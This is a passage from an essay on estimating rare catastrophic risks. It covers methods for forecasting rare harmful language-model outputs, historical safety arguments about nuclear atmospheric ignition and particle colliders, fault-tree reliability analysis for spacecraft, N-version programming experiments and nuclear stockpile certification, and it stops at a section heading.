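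Neither approach is reliable for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied outputs with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the output, so its estimate was zero. One form of activation extrapolation avoids zeros by splitting each recorded internal state into two parts and recombining parts from different inputs, so that a thousand inputs give a million combinations. But it removes only the correlation between the two parts before treating them as independent, and it mostly overestimated the rare probabilities.

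Parulekar and Liu's own method divides the path to a rare event into stages. For the machine, testers might first estimate how often at least twelve conditions hold, then how often at least fourteen hold in those cases, and so on, and then multiply the results. When the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat activation extrapolation on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because its estimates tended to be too high.

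The second way of scoring suits a decision where failure would do far more harm than success would do good. In such a decision, an estimate of zero from a failed search is the worst result, because people may take it to mean there is no danger. Parulekar and Liu also criticise Wu and Hilton for using the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them. Nobody would know those probabilities before a real attempt, so the methods could perform worse in practice than they did in the comparison.

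### Extrapolating from the worst cases so far

Testers who know little about a system's workings can still study its near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, does this with *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to predict the largest flood in a century from shorter records. For each test question, the researchers estimated the probability that a language model would give a particular harmful answer. They used the highest of these probabilities to forecast the maximum probability among the many more questions that users would ask.

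They could forecast how often users would ask especially dangerous questions even when the tests had included none. A rival method that assumed log-normally distributed probabilities did much worse. It underestimated the most extreme values only moderately, but as a result it greatly underestimated how often they would occur.

Such forecasts are sensitive to the shape of the curve, as the machine shows. In 10,000 runs, we would expect at least sixteen conditions to hold about 59 times and at least seventeen about 13 times, or 4.6 times less often. If each further condition reduced the number by the same factor, all twenty would hold once in about 75,000 runs. The real probability is 14 times smaller, because the factor increases with each added condition. Extreme value theory gives better reasons for choosing a curve, but no curve fitted to ordinary runs would predict a power surge that had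 not happened yet.

The forecasts also depend on testers knowing what kinds of questions users will ask and having an estimated probability of harm for every test question. Jones and colleagues obtained these estimates by brute-force sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to get them with less computation through importance sampling. This method steers a copy of the model towards harmful answers, so that they appear more often, and then corrects the estimates for the steering.

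### Whether calculation can replace sampling

Since 2025, ARC has pursued a conjecture it calls the *matching sampling principle*. Roughly, for any type of neural network there should be a method that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, estimates the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The method must be *mechanistic*, which ARC has not formally defined but uses to mean that the method never assumes untested inputs behave like tested ones.

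Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for its average output. If the only available argument suggested an average of 0, a mechanistic method would adjust that estimate only for the 100 known results, giving 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, which is practically zero. This seems unreasonable for an ordinary program, since random samples are usually representative. ARC accepts this weakness because it hopes that explaining the network's structure will more than compensate for it, especially for failures too rare to appear in any sample.

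*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest result so far. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network that passes numbers through a series of layers. The paper estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights without running any inputs through it. The method starts with a known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer would change it. It describes the distribution using averages, correlations between pairs of values, and higher-order *cumulants*, which capture relations among three or more values. Correlations between pairs may not be enough on their own, as the machine with six hidden coins shows.

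For networks with two hidden layers, each 256 values wide, the best versions had about a thousandth of the mean squared error of random sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the advantage fell to a factor of 10 to 100. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues proved that their method outperforms sampling at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough, but they do not know whether any such method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit.

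The method did especially well on rare events. With the computing time needed for 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent. Random sampling would usually produce no such event in that time, so it would be less accurate on average than guessing that the probability is zero.

ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd have since invited others to improve on these methods. The first phase used networks with 32 layers, where sampling had the advantage. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial summary prepared with help from a language model, describes one mechanistic entry that reduced the error of an ARC method by 77 per cent but still had about eight times the error of sampling with carefully chosen inputs. The same team had more success combining the two approaches. It calculated what should happen in the first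 nine layers and used the result to correct its samples, which reduced the final error by about 18 per cent. The second phase uses networks that are four times as wide and half as deep. It closes on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

All of these networks have random weights, so they do nothing useful. Training adds structure that the calculations would have to take into account, and reading the weights afterwards may not be enough to find it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers think it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. Studying the weights of a neural network scrambled in this way would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to record the structure as training creates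 it, but according to the post, the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

In *returning to arc*, the group's executive director says it is very likely that every such network has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding one is about as easy as training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI overtakes its work. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

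## Limiting a risk by physical theory and natural evidence

People can sometimes rule out a disaster without analysing a system in detail. They may be able to show that the disaster would break a physical law that has held up in many other experiments. For example, a fire that loses heat faster than it produces it will go out, whatever lit it. Or they may find that the same thing has already happened many times in nature without causing a disaster.

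Natural events can count as failure-free tests. If nature has produced N events like those in a planned experiment without a disaster, the usual formula puts the risk from n planned events at no more than about 3n/N, with 95 per cent confidence. Physicists have used this argument for risks to the whole Earth because N can be far larger than the number of tests anyone could run. As with tests, the natural events must resemble the planned ones, and people must have been able to notice a disaster if one had happened.

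### Whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942, Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, suggested that its heat might fuse light nuclei in the air or sea. Fusion would release more heat, which could fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere had burned. The best-known written answer is LA-602, a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946.

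They compared the energy that hot air would produce with the energy it would lose. When nitrogen nuclei collide at high speed, some react and release energy. The nuclei share this energy with the surrounding electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it.

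Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the reaction rate. They assumed that two nuclei would react whenever they touched, and they chose a high figure for the energy released. They found that, at any temperature, the air would lose more energy to radiation than it gained, according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

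The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees. This figure already includes the exaggerated reaction rate. In experiments, nitrogen had reacted with neutrons and helium nuclei at most about a sixteenth as readily as the physicists assumed it would react with itself. If the true rate were that low, the safety factor would be about 26.

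A bomb would also have great difficulty heating enough air. The hot region had to be wide enough for the reaction products to deposit much of their energy inside it, and the physicists considered a sphere with a radius of 57 metres. By their figures, heating that sphere to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material, even if all the energy went into the air. The first plutonium bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In a much larger hot region, light would collide with electrons on its way out and carry off even more of their energy.

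Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the physicists still left open a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way. They also thought that the complexity of their argument and the lack of good experiments made further work highly desirable. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that such a reaction could spread in the sea only if the water had twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone ignited it with a bomb of 20 million megatons.

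### What the physicists knew before the first test

Trinity, the first atomic explosion, took place in New Mexico in July 1945, and the physicists finished their report, LA-602, thirteen months later. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) wrongly dates the report to about six months before the test, which makes the decision to go ahead look better documented than it was.

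There had been earlier calculations. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how Teller took his worry to Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, and Bethe and others examined it. In a 1991 interview, Bethe credited Konopinski with settling the question. But Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. He wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison. Even so, we cannot tell from the margins in LA-602 how much confidence was justified in July 1945.

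A widely repeated figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any calculation could have produced such a figure, and LA-602 contains no probability. Bethe told him through a colleague that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. A safety factor compares energy losses with gains. To turn it into a probability of disaster, one would have to judge how likely it was that the physicists had left out something important.

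### Collisions that nature has already produced

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it could destroy the Earth, so the laboratory asked a group of physicists to investigate. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues dismissed the possibility of a black hole on theoretical grounds. Even with generous assumptions, gravity in a collision would be about 10²² times too weak to form one.

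They could not use theory to rule out another danger, *vacuum decay*, as firmly. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision might then tip it into a different one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The physicists assessed this danger using cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei had taken place at comparable energies in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing RHIC's collisions by the cosmic-ray collisions gives a limit on the risk of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Nuclei as heavy as gold are much rarer in cosmic rays, so the limit for gold is weaker, at 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

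The physicists paid most attention to *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks. A dangerous strangelet would absorb ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to be dangerous, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would need a negative charge. The physicists gave theoretical reasons to doubt each condition.

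They also looked for evidence on the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Over 5 billion years, cosmic rays have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface, and none has turned the Moon into strange matter. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet it created would be moving fast and might break apart in further collisions before it could stop. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could form almost at rest and survive.

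A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tried to avoid this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of the strangelets made in these collisions would move slowly enough to end up in new stars, which would then explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to be common. However, a strangelet that decayed after slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second would disappear long before it reached a star but might still last long enough to do harm on Earth.

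Jaffe and colleagues thought that these loopholes required contrived assumptions, and they relied mainly on the theoretical arguments. They were right that a loophole in the evidence does not make strangelets more likely, but it does weaken the natural evidence as a check on the theory, because that evidence limits the risk only if strangelets behave as the theory leads physicists to expect.

### Black holes that might stay in the Earth

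CERN designed its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to collide protons with a total energy of 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts). Some cosmic rays hit the Earth with collision energies above 100 TeV, so cosmic rays have already produced anything the LHC could produce. Under some theories with extra dimensions, this could include microscopic black holes. Physicists expect such black holes to decay in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines what would happen if they did not decay.

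A black hole made by a cosmic ray would travel at nearly the speed of light. If it had an electric charge, it would lose energy to the surrounding matter and stop inside the Earth or, if it were heavier than about 7 TeV, inside the Sun. The Earth and the Sun have survived for billions of years, which is good evidence that charged black holes are harmless. A neutral one would hit only about one particle on its way through the Earth. The LHC might make a few neutral black holes slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold, so the Earth's survival of cosmic rays does not show that those would be safe.

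Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs, the remains of burnt-out stars. A white dwarf can have the mass of the Sun in a volume the size of the Earth, so it is dense enough to stop even neutral black holes in the cases where they could threaten the Earth. By their estimate, a suitable white dwarf would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years, even if all the cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which make fewer black holes than protons do. Strong magnetic fields drain energy from incoming cosmic rays, so the argument works only for stars with weak fields. They listed eight such stars, four of them about a billion years old or more.

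How quickly a black hole would grow depends on the distance over which extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If this distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left to shine. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes would already have destroyed the old white dwarfs. These ranges together cover every possible distance, so none would endanger the Earth and still have let the white dwarfs survive.

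Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide further evidence. Their magnetic fields block most of the relevant cosmic rays, but a cosmic ray could hit a companion star and make a neutral black hole that would continue into the neutron star. This argument is less secure because it depends on how many of the most energetic cosmic rays are protons.

Giddings and Mangano's argument about black holes is better than the one about strangelets and the Moon. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in stars. They also calculated the growth from how matter behaves far from a black hole, which physicists understand well. Their conclusion therefore does not depend on the theory of black hole decay, as they intended.

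### How low the limit has to be

Even a valid limit on a risk may be too high to justify going ahead. The first version of the RHIC review used the Moon's survival to limit the strangelet risk to about 1 in 5 billion, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50,000, depending on the assumptions. It said the two weaker limits left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent replied that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth.

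He later suggested how the mistake might have arisen. On the most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then have been about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, practically zero. But if the risk from RHIC were only 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster but only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

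The CERN group made a similar mistake. It calculated that the risk over RHIC's ten years was at most 1 in 50 million, and concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were at that limit, running the collider for that long would have about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth.

Kent proposed multiplying the limit on the probability of catastrophe by the number of people who would die. With a population of 6 billion, the CERN group's limit gives up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest limit in the revised RHIC review, 1 in 100,000, gives up to 60,000. Kent thought that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public, so no government should accept a risk with the same expected number of deaths.

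He also compared the limits with British policy on nuclear waste, which capped the risk of killing about five people at one in a million per year. To keep expected deaths from a global catastrophe to the same number, its probability would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. He estimated that counting future generations equally would lower the limit to about 10⁻²².

Kent objected to physicists deciding what risk the public should bear without comparing it with any other standard. He did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. The physicists had calculated upper limits, not estimates, so the true risk could be zero, and he left open whether the theoretical arguments were sufficient on their own. After his criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions and wrote that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

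Some of those involved had proposed comparing the risk with that of an asteroid causing human extinction, perhaps one in a billion per year. Kent found this unconvincing, because a natural danger does not entitle anyone to add another. He accepted that his figures might be too strict if an experiment brought large benefits. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, notes that agencies sometimes accept considerably higher risks for that reason. Kent's method fits the threshold B / (B + L), which also depends on the benefit. But a limit of 10⁻²² is probably impossible to establish by argument, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is much greater.

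### What survivors can learn from having survived

Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed every century. After ten centuries, about 349 would survive. If the risk were 1 per cent, about 904 would survive. In both cases, the survivors would look back on ten safe centuries, although those in the first case would face ten times the risk.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that the Earth's survival alone does not show that such catastrophes are rare, because no one would have been alive to observe its destruction. They suggest using evidence from places whose destruction would not have killed the observers. For example, none of the solar system's other planets has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter. The argument from white dwarfs also avoids the problem, because people on Earth would have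 survived the loss of a distant white dwarf.

Vacuum decay is harder to limit because it spreads at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another place before it reached them. Anyone who counts the 10⁴⁷ harmless collisions must live somewhere that vacuum decay has not reached.

Tegmark and Bostrom tried to limit this risk using the date when the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Let τ be the average time before vacuum decay destroys a region of space. The probability that a region survives to time t is then e^(−t/τ). If habitable planets form at a rate f(t), the formation dates that observers find should follow a distribution proportional to

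f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

If τ were a billion years, a planet that formed 4.1 billion years before the Earth would have been about 60 times as likely to last until observers had evolved on it. Most observers would therefore live on older planets. The Earth formed late, which suggests that τ is longer, at least 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence or 1.1 billion years with 99.9 per cent confidence.

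Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that this reasoning fails for most catastrophes. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, so planets that form late are as likely to survive their first few billion years as planets that form early. The reasoning is valid only for a catastrophe that can destroy a region before its planets form, as vacuum decay could. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for finding loopholes and used the formation date only for vacuum decay.

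With that restriction, survivorship makes little difference to the RHIC result. If τ is at least 1.1 billion years, we would expect at most about 12 vacuum decays in the universe's 13.7 billion years. Allowing for 12 instead of one raises the limit based on iron collisions from 2 × 10⁻³⁶ to about 2.5 × 10⁻³⁵.

Tegmark and Bostrom claimed that accelerators had at most a 10⁻¹² chance per year of destroying the Earth. They assumed that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators. Kent replied that the RHIC review, on its most cautious assumptions, supported a factor of only ten. He also doubted that 10⁻¹² was small enough to be reassuring.

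In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom extended the worry about survivorship to the geological record. They argued that the record may understate the risk of large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, because nobody would be here to study it if such an event had recently wiped out our ancestors. They called this effect the *anthropic shadow*. EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* lists several later criticisms. One of them, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024), denies that the effect biases estimates of catastrophic risk.

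Of the 1,000 planets, 904 survive under the lower risk and 349 under the higher one. If people treat their planet's survival as evidence, the lower risk therefore becomes about 2.6 times more credible relative to the higher one. People who take their own existence for granted can learn nothing from their survival about which risk is real. People facing a single attempt can avoid having to settle this dispute by looking for evidence such as the old white dwarfs, whose destruction they could have lived to see.

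### Predicting the power of a bomb

American weapon designers also used physical theory to predict what their bombs would do. One of their two designs in 1945, the uranium bomb, fired one piece of uranium into another to make a mass large enough for a chain reaction. The designers understood this mechanism well and had little uranium to spare, so they never tested a complete bomb before using one to destroy Hiroshima.

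The Manhattan Project could not use the uranium bomb's gun design for plutonium. Plutonium from its reactors gave off so many stray neutrons that the chain reaction would have started too early and blown the pieces apart. The plutonium bomb instead used timed explosives to crush a ball of plutonium evenly. Nobody had done this before, and a small timing error could have made the bomb fail, so the project tested the design at Trinity before using it on Nagasaki. Both designs worked. One success with the uranium bomb is weak evidence that skipping its test was justified, but it was reasonable to demand more evidence for the less familiar mechanism.

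The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that they had misjudged the fuel. Only 40 per cent of its lithium was lithium-6, which they counted on to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated the rest, lithium-7, as almost inert. But The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon* describes how neutrons from the explosion turned lithium-7 into tritium as well. Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands.

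Bravo's designers underestimated its yield by a factor of 2.5 because they left out an important reaction. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had underestimated the energy gains in air by as much, their lowest safety factor of 1.6 would not have been enough. But they had allowed for this kind of mistake by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. They also had a large margin in energy, since even Bravo released less than a thousandth of the energy needed to heat their 57-metre sphere to the dangerous temperature. Bravo's planners could have made a similar worst-case assumption, that all the lithium might produce tritium, when they decided which islands to evacuate. They would then have prepared for a much larger explosion.

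## Testing the parts and calculating the whole

Few machines have a simple physical limit that rules out failure. A Mars lander has thousands of parts, many of which could ruin the landing if they failed, and nobody can rehearse the whole landing on Earth. Engineers can instead test the parts separately and use the results to calculate how likely the whole lander is to fail.

Engineers begin with a *failure modes and effects analysis*, which lists the ways each part could fail and how each failure would affect the rest of the system. They then draw a *fault tree*, which starts from the failure they want to avoid and works back to the events that could cause it. If several events would all have to happen together, they join them with an "and" and multiply their probabilities, assuming the events are independent. If any one event would be enough, they join them with an "or" and add the probabilities,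 which is nearly exact when all are small. *Probabilistic risk assessment* combines such calculations with estimates of how bad each outcome would be.

Suppose a lander will crash if its parachute tears, its engine does not start, both of its radars fail, or both of the igniters that release the parachute fail.

| Cause of a crash | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The parachute tears | 1/500 | 0.20 per cent |
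| The engine does not start | 1/200 | 0.50 per cent |
| Both radars fail | 1/50 × 1/50 | 0.04 per cent |
| Both igniters fail | 1/100 × 1/100 | 0.01 per cent |
| Any of these | Sum | 0.75 per cent |

The engine accounts for two-thirds of the risk. Halving its failure probability would reduce the total to 0.5 per cent, while adding a third radar would hardly change it.

By the formula for failure-free tests, engineers would need about 400 successful landings to show with 95 per cent confidence that the lander fails less than 0.75 per cent of the time. About 150 tests would be enough for a radar, because it has a backup and so can be less reliable than the lander. But the engine would need about 600 tests and the parachute about 1,500, because a part without a backup has to be more reliable than the whole lander.

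Engineers can avoid some of this testing by measuring a part's strength. If several parachutes all tear at about three times the expected load, engineers may learn more from those few tests than from hundreds of ordinary openings. But testing the parts won't correct an incomplete list of causes of failure. The calculated total leaves out any cause that nobody thought of, such as the slow leak that probably destroyed Mars Observer.

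### The James Webb telescope

A *single point of failure* is a part or step that has no backup and would stop the whole system from working if it failed. The James Webb Space Telescope had 344 of them. It launched on 25 December 2021 folded inside a rocket and had to unfold on the way to its orbit about a million miles away, where no astronaut could repair it. Northrop Grumman's *One Shot to Do the Impossible* explains that no facility was large enough to test the whole observatory under operating conditions.

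If the 344 items failed independently, each with probability p, the telescope would survive them all with probability (1 − p)³⁴⁴. For a 95 per cent chance of success, p could be no more than about 1.5 in 10,000. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a single item met that limit would take about 20,000 trials without a failure.

*Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms* (Kalia, Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers estimated the reliability of 178 release devices. Each device held something in place until an electric current broke a fuse wire and freed a nut. The engineers simulated variations in the current and the thickness of the wire, and calculated that a device would fire with a probability of 0.9996. This was significantly lower than the supplier's figure, which was not based on data from tests or earlier missions.

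After one device failed on the ground in late 2019, the supplier redesigned it. The engineers then estimated how often workers would make a mistake at each step of assembly and how often inspectors would miss it. On cautious assumptions, each device had a reliability between 0.9994 and 0.9996. If failures were independent, the chance of all 178 devices working would be only 90 to 93 per cent. The 7 to 10 per cent risk of at least one failure would exceed the 5 per cent allowed for all 344 items in the calculation above.

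Every device worked. Kalia and colleagues credit a programme of extra inspections, which may well have helped. But the telescope would probably have succeeded even if its chance of success had been only 90 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the success multiplies the odds favouring an estimate of 99 per cent over one of 90 per cent by only 1.1.

The engineers had good reason not to rely on the calculation alone. A 2018 review found that workers had damaged valves with the wrong solvent, dozens of screws had come loose from the sunshield during a vibration test, and faulty wiring had applied too much voltage to some equipment. A model of a fuse wire cannot predict such mistakes. Kalia and colleagues warn that reliability calculations do not fully account for workmanship, tight clearances or interactions between hardware and software. The team therefore added checks throughout assembly, including about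 600 inspection points at the launch site.

The number of single points of failure is a poor measure of risk. Thomas Zurbuchen, then NASA's head of science, said in Many Worlds' *The Many Ways The James Webb Space Telescope Could Fail* (2021) that Webb had three times as many as a Mars landing. If a landing has about 115, and each has a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of failing, more than 98 per cent of landings should succeed, but far fewer have.

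### Failures that backups share

If a main channel and its backup each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million uses. The probability is higher if a *common-cause failure* can defeat both at once, as when Viking 1's misdirected antenna also disabled its automatic backup.

A simple model assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both. If each channel has a failure probability of p, the probability that both fail is about

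βp + [(1 − β)p]²

When p is 1 in 1,000 and β is 5 per cent, the first term is 5 in 100,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. The pair therefore fails about 50 times as often as two independent channels would. A third channel with the same weakness would remove most of the second term but leave the first unchanged. Reducing β to 1 per cent would lower the total to about 1.1 in 100,000. Engineers who already have two channels should therefore usually look for shared causes before adding a third. They might give each channel its own power supply or buy the two from different manufacturers.

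The value of β is hard to establish for a new system because shared failures are rare. In the example, testers would see about one shared failure in 20,000 uses of the pair. They can look for shared power supplies and shared software, but they cannot be sure they have found every connection.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Backup copies of a program don't protect against its faults, because every copy has the same faults. Engineers have tried to get around this with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority result. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that programs written independently would fail independently.

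Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for deciding from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

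The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two occasions, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California failed in all of those cases. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

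Some students made the same mistake when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. They tested for an angle of zero between the points but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

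Voting would still have helped. An average program failed about 700 times in the million cases. Assuming that two wrong programs always outvote a correct one, the published counts imply that a randomly chosen group of three would have failed about 37 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once. The vote made failure about 19 times less likely, but a calculation that assumed independence would have given an improvement of more than 600 times. The six programs that never failed did better than the vote, but nobody could have identified them from the acceptance tests, which all 27 had passed.

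Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misstating what it had done. The original paper acknowledged that the experiment covered one small problem, that most of the programmers had little professional experience, and that other programs might share fewer faults. But the programmer with the most experience of this kind of software had also made several of the shared mistakes. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* adds that no practical experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require.

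Two programs can also be useful without a vote if the system has a safe way to stop. Swedish State Railways compared the results of two programs and turned the signals red if the results differed. A lander approaching the ground cannot stop safely, so it needs at least one program to be right and a way to tell which one.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have revived interest in the method by making extra versions simple to produce. But versions from the same model could easily contain the same mistakes, so anyone who uses them should measure how often they fail together.

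### Certifying nuclear weapons without exploding them

The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. The directors of its three weapons laboratories must still report each year on whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether test explosions need to resume. In 2001 the laboratories began using a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU). Goodwin and Juzaitis set it out in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* as a common framework for the two laboratories that design the nuclear explosives.

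Engineers divide a weapon's operation into stages and find the threshold that each stage must pass. The margin, M, is the distance between the expected performance and the threshold. The uncertainty, U, covers how far either might be from its estimate. Engineers then calculate M/U for each stage.

The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, illustrates this with a detonator that needs 100 volts to fire, give or take 5. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin (M) is 50 volts and the total uncertainty (U) is 15, so M/U is about 3.3. Even in the worst case, the system would supply 140 volts to a detonator that needed 105. A ratio above 1 means a stage should work in the worst case the engineers consider credible, but they want a much higher ratio because their estimates of the uncertainties may be wrong.

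The ratio alone does not give the probability of failure. If the uncertainty in the detonator's margin follows a bell curve and U is one standard deviation, a ratio of 3.3 implies about one failure in 2,300 uses. If U is two standard deviations, the same ratio implies less than one failure in 70 billion uses. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* reports that the laboratories had no agreed rule about which definition of U to use, and that the real uncertainties might not follow a bell curve.

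The National Research Council, which reviewed QMU at the request of Congress, called it "a sound and valuable framework" and recommended using it more widely. It also concluded that QMU alone could not certify a weapon. The laboratories had not identified every stage that needed a margin. Their simulations left out some physical processes, described others crudely, and relied on four adjustable numbers, fitted to old test results, to fill the largest gaps in understanding. A simulation that fit past explosions would not necessarily be accurate for a different weapon, so designers still had to judge its accuracy from experience. The Council quotes a senior manager at one laboratory who said that quantifying uncertainty was a goal rather than a reality.

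The Council also warned against treating ignorance and variation alike, because a backup helps only with variation. If 10 per cent of weapons have a manufacturing defect, using two raises the chance that at least one works from 90 to 99 per cent. If the 10 per cent instead reflects doubt about whether a material used in all of them will work, the chance stays at 90 per cent, because if the material fails, both weapons fail.

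Designers can make a weapon easier to certify by giving up some performance. The National Research Council's *QMU and the RRW Program* describes a proposed replacement warhead that would have produced less explosive power for its weight in exchange for larger margins. The Council thought laboratories could, in principle, certify such a design without a nuclear test if M/U was above about 3 and the design was similar enough to weapons that had already worked. The laboratories could compare it with records of about 1,200 American nuclear tests, but they had no agreed way to measure similarity. Increasing one margin could also reduce another. Adding plutonium, for example, makes the first stage more powerful but might make an accidental explosion more likely.

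Margins can shrink with age because radioactive decay slowly damages plutonium. *Plutonium Aging* (2026), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, reports that researchers began to see some effects after 2010, but that the changes were gradual and did not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. The United States is nevertheless preparing to resume explosive tests. In Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*, a senior official justifies this by citing suspected secret tests in China.

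### Challenger and Hubble

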